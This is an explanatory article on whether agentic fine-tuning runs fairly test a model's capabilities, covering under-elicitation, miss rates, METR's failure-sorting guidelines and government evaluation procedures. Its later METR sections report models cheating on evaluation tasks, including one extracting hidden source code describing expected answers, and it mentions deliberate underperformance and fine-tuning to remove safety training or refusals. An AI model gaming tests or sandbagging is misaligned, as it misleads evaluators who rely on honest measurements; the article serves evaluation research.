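# How to tell whether an evaluator's agentic fine-tuning run was a fair test of a model

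## What an agentic fine-tuning run is, and what a failed one can mean

An agentic fine-tuning run further trains an existing AI model to carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a command line, a web browser or a code editor. Developers do these runs to make products. Evaluators, who may work for the developer, for a government institute or independently, do them to find out what a model could do for someone who put real work into it. They call this work elicitation, which covers anything done after a model's original training to bring out what it can do, including prompts, tools and fine-tuning. If the model still cannot break into a test network, for example, the evaluators may conclude that the ability is out of its reach. But the model may have failed because the experiment was poor. This is called under-elicitation when the measured score is below what the model could reach with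 the effort the evaluation is meant to represent, and it can produce the same low score as inability.

### Why evaluators train a model before judging it

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers produced by its training, can train it further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a malicious actor could do so to optimise the model for a harmful purpose or to undo its safety training. The released model's score therefore understates what the model could do after more training. For open-weight models, whose weights the public can download, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that developers should assess what a well-resourced actor could extract by fine-tuning, and should treat ordinary input-output tests as a lower bound on the worst case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*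 (2026) calls for the same kind of analysis but notes that it is still unclear how to do it rigorously.

Few developers report adversarial fine-tuning tests of their models. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had published such tests before release.

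Even modest fine-tuning can raise a model's score well above its score as shipped. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports results for three small open models trained on the same web-navigation data and tested on WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of tasks on websites. Llama-3.1-8B went from 2.42% to 22.42%, GLM-4-9B from 5.45% to 16.97%, and Qwen2.5-7B from 3.03% to 7.27%. Llama scored lowest before training and highest after it, so the shipped scores were a poor guide to how the models would rank once trained. Qwen's smaller gain is hard to interpret, because an evaluator would see the same 7.27% whether the model had little more capability to draw out or the data suited it badly.

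### One run from start to finish

*Orchard* (Peng, Yao et al., 2026) describes a run in enough detail to follow. The run was meant to produce an agent that repairs software rather than a safety verdict, but an evaluator goes through the same stages.

The run starts from a base model, here Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. An evaluator trains the model under test, so the choice of model is mostly settled. The evaluator still has to choose between the raw model before its developer taught it to converse, the released model, and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from in between.

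The evaluator next needs tasks, each with an instruction, a sandbox where the agent can act without affecting real systems, and an automatic grader. Orchard's software tasks come from real GitHub issues and code changes. Each includes the code to repair and tests that a correct repair must pass.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate recorded examples of good behaviour. Peng and colleagues had two larger models attempt each task five times, and after filtering they kept 107,185 transcripts covering 19,287 tasks. A transcript is the full record of what the agent read, wrote and did in one attempt. Training then adjusts the smaller model's weights to minimise

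−Σ log π(aₜ | hₜ),

where aₜ is the next piece of text the larger model wrote, hₜ is everything that came before it, and π is the probability the smaller model gives to writing the same thing. Tool outputs stay out of the sum, because the agent has to read those and not produce them. About 30% of the transcripts were failed attempts, and from these the team used only the stretches where the agent was making headway. After SFT the model solved 64.3% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 human-checked software issues.

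Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on its own attempts and makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Each complete attempt during training is a rollout. Orchard compares eight rollouts of the same task at a time and gives rollout i the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation),

where rᵢ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Say a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and three of the eight succeed. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.48, so each success gets about +1.29 and each failure about −0.77, and training pushes the model toward what the successes had in common. If all eight fail, no rollout stands above the average and the task teaches the model nothing. For this reason the team first ran the SFT model eight times on every candidate task and kept only tasks that it solved at least once but in no more than half of its attempts,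 about 2,000 in all. RL brought the score to 67.5%.

A run produces many checkpoints, and the evaluator has to pick one. The usual guide is a validation curve, which plots success at intervals on tasks kept out of training. The choice can matter because the best checkpoint for one ability may not be the best for another. In the training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026), a coding stage raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 65.6% to 67.8%, but the checkpoint the team eventually shipped scored 65.6%. The shipped checkpoint did better on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, scoring 42.7% against the coding-stage checkpoint's 40.2%.

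The last stage is the test, on tasks not used for training or for choosing the checkpoint. It needs a scaffold (the prompts, tools and control loop that turn a model into an agent) and a harness (the software that hosts the tasks, runs the agent and grades the result). Many papers, including Orchard, also call the scaffold a harness. Test conditions should normally match training conditions. For example, *SWE-Next* (2026), a smaller recipe of the same type, allows its agents 40 steps both when it collects training examples and when it tests the trained model.

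### From "it still failed" to "it cannot"

Suppose an evaluator completes all of these stages and the model still fails. The question is whether this shows that the model cannot do the task. Here "cannot" means that the model would stay below a set level even if someone put in as much effort as the evaluation is meant to represent. It doesn't matter whether training uncovers an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one, since either would serve an attacker.

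A failed run is stronger evidence that a model is incapable when the miss rate, the share of capable models that would fail the same run, is low. Suppose half of 200 models are capable and no incapable model ever passes. If the run misses 10% of capable models, 110 models fail and 10 of those are capable, so a model that fails has a 9% chance of being capable. If the run misses 70%, 170 models fail and 70 of those are capable, so the chance is 41%. The evaluator started at 50%, so failing the second run is very weak evidence that a model is incapable.

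The general rule is simple. A failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable by the miss rate. The starting odds therefore count for as much as the run does:

| Chance of capability before the run | After a failure, miss rate 10% | Miss rate 30% | Miss rate 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 7% | 15% |
| 50% | 9% | 23% | 41% |
| 80% | 29% | 55% | 74% |

In the bottom row, similar models already do the task, so an evaluator should start out about 80% confident that the model can do it too. Even after a good run fails, there is still more than a one-in-four chance that the model is capable.

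Results in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) suggest that a miss rate of 70% is plausible. As released, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solves 5.3% of a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified. It solved 1.0% after RL alone, but 35.7% when a modest SFT stage came before the RL. An evaluator who tried only RL could have written that the model had been trained on agentic tasks and had, if anything, got worse.

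The RL formula above suggests why. A model that almost never succeeds produces groups in which every rollout fails, leaving nothing to reinforce. (Raoof and colleagues used a slightly different formula with the same property.) RL alone still raised the score from 1.3% to 7.8% on a set of command-line tasks chosen to span several levels of difficulty, so someone checking only whether the training code had any effect would have found no problem.

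The choice of data had a similar effect. Raoof and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by SFT separately on tasks from each of 95 sources, with 10,000 examples and identical settings each time. Scores on the same 100-task sample ranged from 32.3% for the best-ranked source to 0.0% for the worst-ranked, which is below the model's score before this training. Both results show a capable model failing under training that somebody could reasonably have chosen. Neither is a miss rate, because measuring one would take many capable models and one fixed procedure.

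A second failed run by the same team usually adds less evidence than an independent one would. Two independent runs that each miss 70% of capable models would both miss only 49% of them, so two failures would lower the 41% chance that the model is capable to 33%. But if the team uses the same broken tasks in both runs, both will fail, and the second adds almost nothing.

### Where a failed experiment can hide

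The most obvious possible explanation for a failed run is that the evaluator stopped training while the model was still improving. The reward curve, which plots average reward on training tasks against training steps, gives some evidence of this. In RL runs that Raoof and colleagues compared, the curve for one data source climbed from 0.06 to 0.36, while the curve for another levelled off at 0.14. A low test score is much weaker evidence of a limit in the model if the curve was still climbing when training stopped than if it had levelled off.

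Training may also have finished but used poor settings. The standard example is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. A rate that is too low barely changes the model, and one that is too high makes it lose skills it had. Casper and colleagues list sensitivity to such settings and to the form of elicitation among the problems that existing toolkits for these tests do not fully address.

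A run can also fail because some tasks are impossible as set or because the grader rejects correct answers. Even well-known benchmarks have such faults. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) notes that Terminal-Bench 2.1 has the same 89 tasks as version 2.0, with 28 of them fixed. A task that needed fixing was not necessarily unsolvable, but if all 28 were, a perfect agent would have scored 69% on the old version. Broken tasks also harm training, because a faulty grader rewards the wrong behaviour.

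Mismatched formats are harder to notice. A model reads messages and tool calls as one sequence of tokens, whose exact layout is set by a chat template, and a model that learned one layout may do badly with another. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open model for mathematics and search, found that mismatched schemas substantially degraded its agents. Beth Barnes, who co-founded the evaluation organisation METR, said in a 2024 interview with Filan, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, that a model can seem much dumber than it is when the format is wrong.

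The remaining possible cause is the scaffold. Peng and colleagues trained a personal-assistant agent that solved 59.6% of its test tasks at least once in three tries. With a stronger scaffold and the same weights, it solved 73.9%. A finding that one model is weaker than another may well hold under a different scaffold. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested six base models under two scaffolds and found that the rankings largely agreed (a rank correlation of about 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). A finding that a model cannot do a task is more likely to change with the scaffold, because it depends on the absolute score.

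### Five views of what makes a run adequate

A run is adequate if it would probably have revealed the ability in a model that had it. People who accept this definition can still disagree about what an evaluator must do to meet it.

- The run is adequate once the evaluator has fixed every failure that has an easy general fix, which is close to METR's approach.
- Adequacy lies in the experimental procedure: the evaluator follows set steps and documents them well enough for others to check.
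- The run need only match the skill, data and money of an assumed attacker, as in the gpt-oss tests by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.
- The procedure must first succeed on a positive control, a model known to have or acquire the ability.
- No failed run sets an upper limit, however careful it was, because an untried method might still work.

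## The view that a run is adequate once its fixable failures are fixed

In March 2024, METR published guidelines for capability elicitation that set a stopping point between testing the model exactly as its developer shipped it and building the best possible agent. The evaluator does some basic training and scaffolding, reads through the remaining failures, and asks whether somebody could easily fix each one. Failures with an easy fix should not count against the model. If the evaluator tested the model only as shipped, someone else might overturn the verdict with an afternoon's work. An evaluator who had to build the best possible agent would never reach a verdict, because an agent can almost always be improved a little more.

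The main attraction of this approach is that it saves work. METR wanted a score that reflects what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, without requiring the evaluator to make all of that improvement first. If an agent fails because it stopped to ask for permission, the evaluator can give permission and let it continue instead of retraining it. Actively looking for fixes also makes it harder for a developer to cheat by tweaking a model to fail the evaluation's particular tasks.

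In a companion protocol, METR reduced the standard to whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the score on the test tasks. Because of the word "predictably", the evaluator only has to rule out known methods that would reliably produce a large gain. If another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might well produce a large gain within a week, but METR does not expect the evaluator to rule that out.

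### The minimum before any failure counts

METR asks for at least basic fine-tuning in instruction following, tool use and general agency (pursuing a goal over many steps without a person's help). The scaffold must let the model reason before it acts, use a command line and see the output, and work on tasks too long to fit in the text it can read at once. The agent should be no worse at these basics than agents built on the previous generation of models. An evaluator with several versions of the agent should use the one that scores highest.

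That last rule would have helped with Qwen3-8B, whose score fell when Raoof and colleagues trained it by RL alone. An evaluator following METR's rule would have gone back to the released version, but would still have missed the large gain from adding SFT before RL. So the rule protects against harmful training but not against leaving out training that would have helped.

### Sorting the failures

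A failure is spurious if it has an easy fix that would work on almost any set of tasks. One example is a bug in the agent's code that cuts off the end of the task instructions. Another is a refusal on ethical grounds, which a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove.

A "real" failure has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether more work would help. The model might reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept, or struggle to use information from earlier in the attempt. The label is a little misleading, since METR accepts that such a failure may be caused by the lack of a tool that would take a lot of work to design.

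The remaining category is tradeoffs, where a fix that helps on one task may hurt performance on others. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry would make it worse at tasks that need care. Or its browsing tool may misread certain websites, each of which needs its own code.

Bugs in the agent, the task or the infrastructure are normally spurious. For bad habits in the model, METR gives three tests:

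- An attentive person with no expertise in the subject could notice the mistake and correct it.
- GPT-4 could learn to identify examples of it with high accuracy.
- The mistake recurs, and mostly in the same direction.

An agent that always assumes its tasks are easier than they are passes the last test, and a line in the prompt might fix the problem. An agent that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates its token budget does not pass, so its failures are real. Similarly, a failure from missing knowledge is spurious if adding the same text to every prompt, such as today's date, would supply that knowledge, but real if every task needs its own hint.

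METR treats a web page that displays wrongly in the browsing tool as a shortfall in the agent, even though it looks like a bug, if fixing it means writing code for that one page. This is because such a fix could amount to fitting the agent to the test.

The GPT-4 test is outdated. Current models can recognise many errors of technical reasoning that GPT-4 would have missed, so more failures would pass the test if an evaluator used a newer model. The category now stays narrow mainly because of the requirement that a non-expert could correct the mistake.

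### From the dev set to the final score

The evaluator starts with the dev set, the tasks used while improving the agent. They find the most important causes of failure, try to remove them, and run the agent again to see which failures remain. METR expects a good-faith attempt to fix real failures too, through training or better scaffolding. Collecting training data from another set of tasks helps keep the agent from merely adapting to the dev set.

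METR allows the evaluator to stop once they have fixed or patched over every spurious failure and have either addressed all the major types of failure, or addressed the top five and found that new types keep emerging as the old ones disappear. The second option limits the work, but it also allows the evaluator to stop while the agent is still improving. If each of the five fixes added four percentage points, a sixth might well help too. METR does not explain why it chose five.

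Next, the evaluator runs the agent on the test tasks, or test set. METR recommends a compute budget for each task of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do it, so that the agent doesn't fail merely for lack of tokens. The evaluator then identifies every failure. If a failure is spurious, the evaluator can fix the cause and rerun the task, patch over the problem and let the agent continue from there, or count the run as a success. Real failures normally count as failures. Tradeoffs do too if the evaluator made a reasonable attempt to fix them on the dev set. Otherwise the evaluator has to treat them as spurious.

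### Twenty failed runs, rescored

Suppose an evaluator gives a fine-tuned model 25 attempts at breaking into test networks and would consider a success rate of 50% dangerous. The model succeeds five times, which is 20%. The evaluator reads the other 20 transcripts and sorts them like this:

| What went wrong | Runs | Category |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused to scan the network | 4 | Spurious |
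| The model waited for approval that nobody was there to give | 2 | Spurious |
| The sandbox crashed | 3 | Spurious |
| The model checked each step until its tokens ran out | 4 | Tradeoff |
| The model misunderstood how the login system worked | 7 | Real |

If the evaluator counts the nine spurious failures as successes, the score rises to 14 out of 25, or 56%, and the model is over the line. This is generous, because a model that refused at the first step might have got stuck at the tenth anyway. Say the evaluator instead fixes the causes and reruns those nine attempts, and three succeed. The score is then 8 out of 25, or 32%. METR's guidelines permit both methods, and here they give opposite verdicts. (If the evaluator had also decided to treat the four tradeoffs as spurious and count them as successes, the first method would have given 72%.)

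It makes sense to start by counting every spurious failure as a success. If the model is still below the threshold, the evaluator can skip the reruns. Here the model is above it, so the reruns are worth doing.

Even 32% is inconclusive, because with only 25 attempts the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 52%, assuming the attempts are independent. METR says that an evaluator who needs to be 95% sure should either repeat the tasks until the whole interval lies below the threshold, with a correction for stopping early, or treat the model as above the threshold.

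Readers could also disagree about the sorting. Another reader might decide that in the two runs where the model waited for approval, it had lost track of its goal, which METR classes as a real failure. Reclassifying those two runs would lower the generous count to 12 out of 25, or 48%, and move the model to the other side of the line.

### Red flags, outside review and attestation

METR lists several warning signs that something has gone wrong even if the sorting looks sensible. One is high variance between runs of the same task. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 could mean that the instructions are ambiguous, that the agent sometimes crashes or that a lucky guess earns high marks. Another is a low success rate on easy tasks. Success should be close to 100% on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest, so an agent that fails easy ones may have been poorly elicited.

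A dev score far above the test score suggests that the evaluator has fitted the agent too closely to the dev set, particularly if the agent fails in different ways on the two sets. The evaluator should then ideally test a less closely fitted version. METR also treats a significant drop in the score after the evaluator has excluded or rerun some attempts as evidence of gaming. In the invented example, the reruns raised the score from 20% to 32%, so this criterion would not indicate gaming.

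A third party can then check the work by reading the test transcripts. Each run counted as a failure needs a summary of what happened and why. The reviewer checks whether the failure was correctly classed as a real failure or tradeoff, and how the evaluators handled similar failures on the dev set, for instance whether they tried to fix them and could not.

Finally, the evaluators sign a declaration that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, that they don't expect another team to do significantly better on the test set, and that any safety margin they have added is large enough. METR suggests checking this afterwards by having another team try. The declaration is a strength of the approach because it commits the evaluators to a prediction that can turn out wrong.

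### Do the categories hold up?

METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the categories are natural clusters, meaning that spurious failures disappear with a little work while real ones tend to persist. The experiment would be simple to design. Researchers would label the failures, spend a few more weeks improving the agent, and see which failures go away. Without that experiment, nobody knows the miss rate of an evaluation that followed the guidelines perfectly.

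METR's *Resources* acknowledges that the errors can go in both directions. An evaluator who treats a real failure as spurious overestimates the model's capability, and one who treats a spurious failure as real underestimates it. Evaluators also underestimate the model when it has a limitation that is easy to fix but never shows up as a specific failure in a transcript.

That last possibility is the most serious problem for a fine-tuning run. METR's list of bugs covers the agent, the tasks and the infrastructure, but not the training. Suppose the evaluator sets the learning rate too high and damages the model. The transcripts may then show an agent that reasons badly about technical matters, which the evaluator would naturally classify as a real failure. If the damage is severe, the model will also fail easy tasks or misuse its tools, and the evaluator will see the red flags. Milder damage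 could pass every check in the guidelines. An evaluator can read every transcript carefully and still not learn that a different training run would have produced a better agent.

### How METR has sorted failures since 2024

METR labelled its 2024 resources version 0.1 and hoped to improve them. Its *Notes*, which lists its informal research up to 16 November 2026, includes no revised guidelines. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* contains the closest thing to an update, a description of its routine for measuring a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's staff choose a scaffold and deal with spurious failures on a small dev set, then run each test task six times and check the results for cheating and for runs that needed more tokens. The process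 takes at least one to two weeks. The description includes no basic fine-tuning, tradeoff category or signed declaration.

METR also left out the fine-tuning when it tested open-weight models in 2025, although anyone could have fine-tuned them. For *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), METR worked only on the scaffold. DeepSeek-V3 tended to repeat the same failing action and to act like a chatbot. Under the 2024 guidelines, these are mostly spurious failures of the kind that basic training for agency should fix. METR seems to have been unsure how much difference such training would make. In the summary, it speculated that more elicitation, such as fine-tuning for agency, would not significantly change the results, but later in the report it speculated that basic training for agency could significantly increase the model's agentic capabilities.

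The next month's test, METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), had similar problems. Less than a week of work on the scaffold noticeably raised the dev score, but the model still sometimes made up tool output, or sent no tool call or several when the prompt asked for exactly one. In June 2025, METR spent only about one workday on elicitation for each of six DeepSeek and Qwen models. METR disclosed these limits and did not present the scores as ceilings. It had also said earlier that it could not confidently put an upper bound on the capabilities of OpenAI's o1-preview. These evaluations measured what the models did with modest help, and provide little evidence about what the models could not do after training.

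METR came closer to its own guidelines in November 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its staff read many failed runs by an earlier checkpoint and found that some failures seemed genuine and others spurious. They traced the spurious ones to tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent did not have. Leaving out seven such tasks raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this a "highly biased procedure", because its staff had looked for faults only in failed runs. They would have missed a faulty task that let a model succeed too easily. But leaving out the same tasks also raised the earlier GPT-5's score by about 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.

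The opposite error, a spurious success, has become harder to ignore. In the same evaluation, METR used an AI monitor to check 385 runs for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, and METR's staff judged 14 of them to be real. Scoring those 14 as failures cut the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. If METR had counted the cheating as success and also dropped the seven faulty tasks, the result would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes, roughly double the lowest estimate, which METR still considered far from concerning.

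By June 2026 the sorting mattered much more. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these measurements robust. It based its judgement that the model was not far ahead of others on other benchmark scores and the general trend in AI capabilities.

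In its 2024 guidelines, METR was cautious about discounting successes, because a developer who wants a low score has a motive to call them spurious. It recommended altering and rerunning a task because of a seemingly spurious success only if there was a clear bug or a new human attempt showed that the task had become much easier. Publishing the score under each way of treating the disputed successes, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, also addresses this concern, because readers can see how much the score depends on that choice.

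Something like the signed declaration is also still used, but part of it now comes from the developer. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. OpenAI is well placed to know this, but it has an interest in the result, and METR did not independently verify the statement.

METR has partly checked whether another team could do better. In February 2026 it compared its default scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models (METR, 2026). Neither seemed to outperform METR's scaffolds in measurements of the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. This is decent evidence that METR's staff had not missed an easy gain from the scaffold, at least for those two models. It isn't evidence of what another team could have gained by fine-tuning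 them.

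## The view that adequacy lies in a documented experimental procedure

METR's approach relies on an evaluator's judgement of each failure, and two honest readers can classify the same transcripts differently. Government institutes have put more weight on experimental design and record-keeping. On this view, a failed run is credible if the evaluator planned the comparison in advance, kept the final test separate from improving the agent, and recorded enough for an outsider to find any mistakes.

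### The UK protocol

The UK government's AI Security Institute set out its procedure in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Its teams had been using inconsistent methods that transferred poorly between models and tasks, which made it hard to build on each other's results. Over two months, the institute standardised the work into a checklist.

Researchers first establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and conduct a pilot study. In a fine-tuning run, the natural baseline is the same model before training, with the same scaffold and token budget. Without that baseline, nobody would have noticed that Qwen3-8B got worse after RL alone. Choosing the analysis early stops an evaluator from trying several comparisons and reporting the most convenient one. A small pilot can expose crashes before the expensive run starts.

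The checklist also covers data leakage, where test tasks or their answers get into the training data, and distribution shift, where the training tasks differ from the test tasks. Leakage makes a model look more capable than it is, so failure despite leakage is fairly strong evidence that the model cannot do the task. Distribution shift casts more doubt on a verdict of "cannot". A model trained to repair Python libraries may do badly at breaking into networks because it was trained on the wrong tasks.

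The AI Security Institute has its researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. Outsiders can also use these reports to judge how hard the team tried. This effort matters because elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, according to research the institute cites.

The protocol also relies on judgment. The institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft". The checklist includes fixing egregious failures and trying every prompting technique that might help, and it treats the more intuitive parts of this work as evolving norms.

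### The American draft and the international document

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a draft, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a set of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft is meant for technical staff at any organisation that evaluates AI systems.

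Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) endorses the draft's structure but asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. It says the draft treats the number of attempts per task mainly as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty. Princeton researchers had run 14 frontier models five times on each task and found that the same agent often got different results under identical conditions.

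Agents with the same low score can benefit differently from repeated attempts. An agent that has a 20% chance of solving each task averages 20%, and so does an agent that always solves the same fifth of the tasks. Given five independent attempts at each task, the first agent would solve about 67% of them, but the second would still solve only 20%.

The comment period closed in March 2026, and other institutes were still citing the draft in July. NIST has since moved on to a related subject. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a draft about uplift, the difference an AI system makes to what a person can do.

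The NIST draft also became a foundation for *Best Practice*, a document by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network brings together institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It completed the document, its first of the kind, in July 2026, as the UK institute announced in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). *Best Practice* is written for third-party evaluators who run existing tests, and its advice on elicitation is more specific than the NIST draft's.

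### Dividing the tasks into three sets

The Network regards tuning an agent on the tasks that produce its final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends splitting the tasks into three sets with no overlap:

- An exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 tasks, for trying things by hand and seeing how the model behaves.
- A tuning set of 70–80% of the tasks, for choosing prompts, parameters and other settings.
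- An evaluation set of 20–30%, which the evaluator does not look at during tuning and uses only for the final score.

With 100 tasks, the split might be 3, 72 and 25. The last 25 should stay sealed because using them to pick the best checkpoint, then reporting its score, would overstate the model's ability. Suppose 20 checkpoints would each solve 20% of such tasks in the long run. If the evaluator tries them all on the same 25 tasks and the results are independent, there is about a 90% chance that at least one will score 32% or more. Checkpoints from one run tend to succeed on the same tasks, which shrinks the overstatement but doesn't remove it.

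This split doesn't suit fine-tuning very well. Seventy-two tasks may be enough to compare prompts but are far too few to train on. Peng and colleagues used about 19,000 tasks for SFT and 2,000 for RL. The training tasks would normally have to come from elsewhere, which brings back the problem of distribution shift. The tuning set would then be used to choose the checkpoint and the scaffold.

The Network says its percentages are only a rule of thumb and the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. So an evaluator who trains on outside tasks could reasonably move some of the 72 into the final test. If the model solves 5 of 25 final tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 9% to 39%. If it solves 10 of 50, the interval narrows to about 11% to 33%.

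### A record of every setting

Evaluators should also record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. For each change, the Network asks evaluators to report what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. It also asks them to keep full logs that include the model version, the code version and a label distinguishing debugging runs from final ones. These records are meant to let other people assess whether the test was fair.

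The Network goes further in its glossary and describes preregistration as best practice. A team that preregisters writes down and approves its experiments and a draft of the report before it starts setting up the model for testing. For a fine-tuning run, the plan could state how many learning rates the team will try and when it will stop training. The team would then find it harder to abandon the search as soon as the model produced a convenient failure.

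Record-keeping doesn't lower the miss rate, because a reproducible result can still be a bad measure of what the model could do. A team could have followed a faultless procedure and still happened to choose the worst data source in Raoof and colleagues' comparison. Anyone who repeated the run from its records would probably have got the same near-zero score.

The records help a reader estimate the miss rate. If a log shows only one data source and one learning rate, the reader has good reason to doubt a verdict of "cannot", and the next team can see what else to try. A complete log would also expose a developer who tried 20 configurations and reported the weakest. But somebody has to read the log, and they can only spot a missing experiment if they know that it might have worked.

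### Checking that the model is running properly

A model can also fail because the software that runs it is faulty. The Network warns about degraded serving, which can result from quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision), bugs in the inference software, provider changes, or a misconfigured chat template. Aggregate scores may not reveal the problem. The risk is greatest when evaluators host the model themselves, as they usually would after fine-tuning an open-weight model.

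The recommended check is to run the five-task exploratory set and investigate any substantial discrepancy with published scores. This takes little effort and can catch a model that has stopped working altogether, but five tasks are too few to catch milder damage. If the published score is 60% and a faulty installation has lowered the model's success rate to 40%, it will still solve at least three of the five tasks about a third of the time.

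After fine-tuning, no published score exists for the new weights. The evaluator can first run the original model on the same installation, with a larger sample, and compare the result with its published score. If the scores agree, the evaluator can load the trained weights and change nothing else. This check would still miss a template that suits the original model but doesn't match the format used in fine-tuning.

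### What the EU Code requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to a legal standard. Providers sign it voluntarily and can then use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

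Appendix 3 of that chapter, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means the result should be accurate in the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and the same when others repeat the work. Signatories can show internal validity, for example, by separating training data from test data, using large enough samples and inspecting transcripts in detail.

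The elicitation requirement is more demanding. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" techniques to minimise under-elicitation and the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of relevant misuse actors and the tools and scaffolds that the model's users are likely to have. The appendix's examples of suitable techniques include fine-tuning, prompting, scaffolding, tools and more test-time computation.

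Under the Code, evaluation teams also need enough compute for long runs and reruns, and access to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, much longer than the roughly one workday per model that METR spent on elicitation in June 2025. Signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and provide it to the EU's AI Office on request.

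### The missing instructions for fine-tuning

None of these bodies explains how to conduct a fine-tuning run that could support a negative verdict:

| Source | Agents | Training the model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, protocol post | Includes scaffolds, tools and multi-agent setups | Absent from its list of techniques |
| NIST, announcement of AI 800-2 | Includes AI agent systems | No mention |
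| The Network, best-practice document | Out of scope, though many of the practices apply | No mention |
| European Commission, EU Code | Requires scaffolds and tools that match expected use | Names fine-tuning but gives no method |

The UK institute's general principles, such as using baselines and pilot studies, make sense for any experiment, so the omission matters less for them than for the Network's detailed advice. An evaluator could follow all of the Network's instructions about prompts, sampling and reasoning effort without learning how long to train, which learning rates to try or how to tell whether the training data suited the model.

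For agents, the Network refers readers to other sources, including METR's 2024 example protocol, so following the procedural approach for an agentic evaluation leads back to the problem of spurious failures. The Network's document also leaves the interpretation of results out of scope, so it doesn't cover how to decide whether a model that still fails is incapable of the task.

The EU Code defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, and best practice as the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as best. These definitions are hard to apply to fine-tuning runs because so few developers have published any. In *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the elicitation practices of eight developers with the Code's Appendix 3.2 and treated fine-tuning as one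 of several suitable measures. On that reading, a signatory could argue that good scaffolding and plenty of test-time compute were enough without fine-tuning.

### Sealed tests and repaired failures

The procedural approach keeps the test set sealed to guard against overfitting, which conflicts with METR's practice of repairing spurious failures during the final test. Those repairs reduce the risk of underestimating what the model can do.

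A defender of the sealed test would say that once evaluators start repairing failures on the final tasks, those tasks become part of the tuning set and the evaluators gain a lot of discretion over the score. They should find the bugs earlier, and with 72 tuning tasks they usually can, because a fault that affects 4% of tasks has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Rarer faults may go unnoticed, but each lowers the score by only a few points.

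METR's side can reply that rare faults add up. If ten faults each affect 1% of tasks, the evaluator should expect to miss about half of them on the tuning set, and those could lower the final score by nearly five points. The final tasks may also cause faults that the tuning tasks never would. A fix general enough to meet METR's definition of a spurious failure is unlikely to overfit. And when the question is whether a model is dangerous, undercounting its successes is usually worse than overcounting them.

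In practice, neither side is quite so strict. METR keeps separate development and test sets. The Network tells evaluators to read transcripts of failed runs, document any problems and consider rerunning the affected parts. The European Commission's Code requires engineering support for fixing bugs and refusals that artificially lower the score, but it doesn't specify whether this work may happen after the final test has begun.

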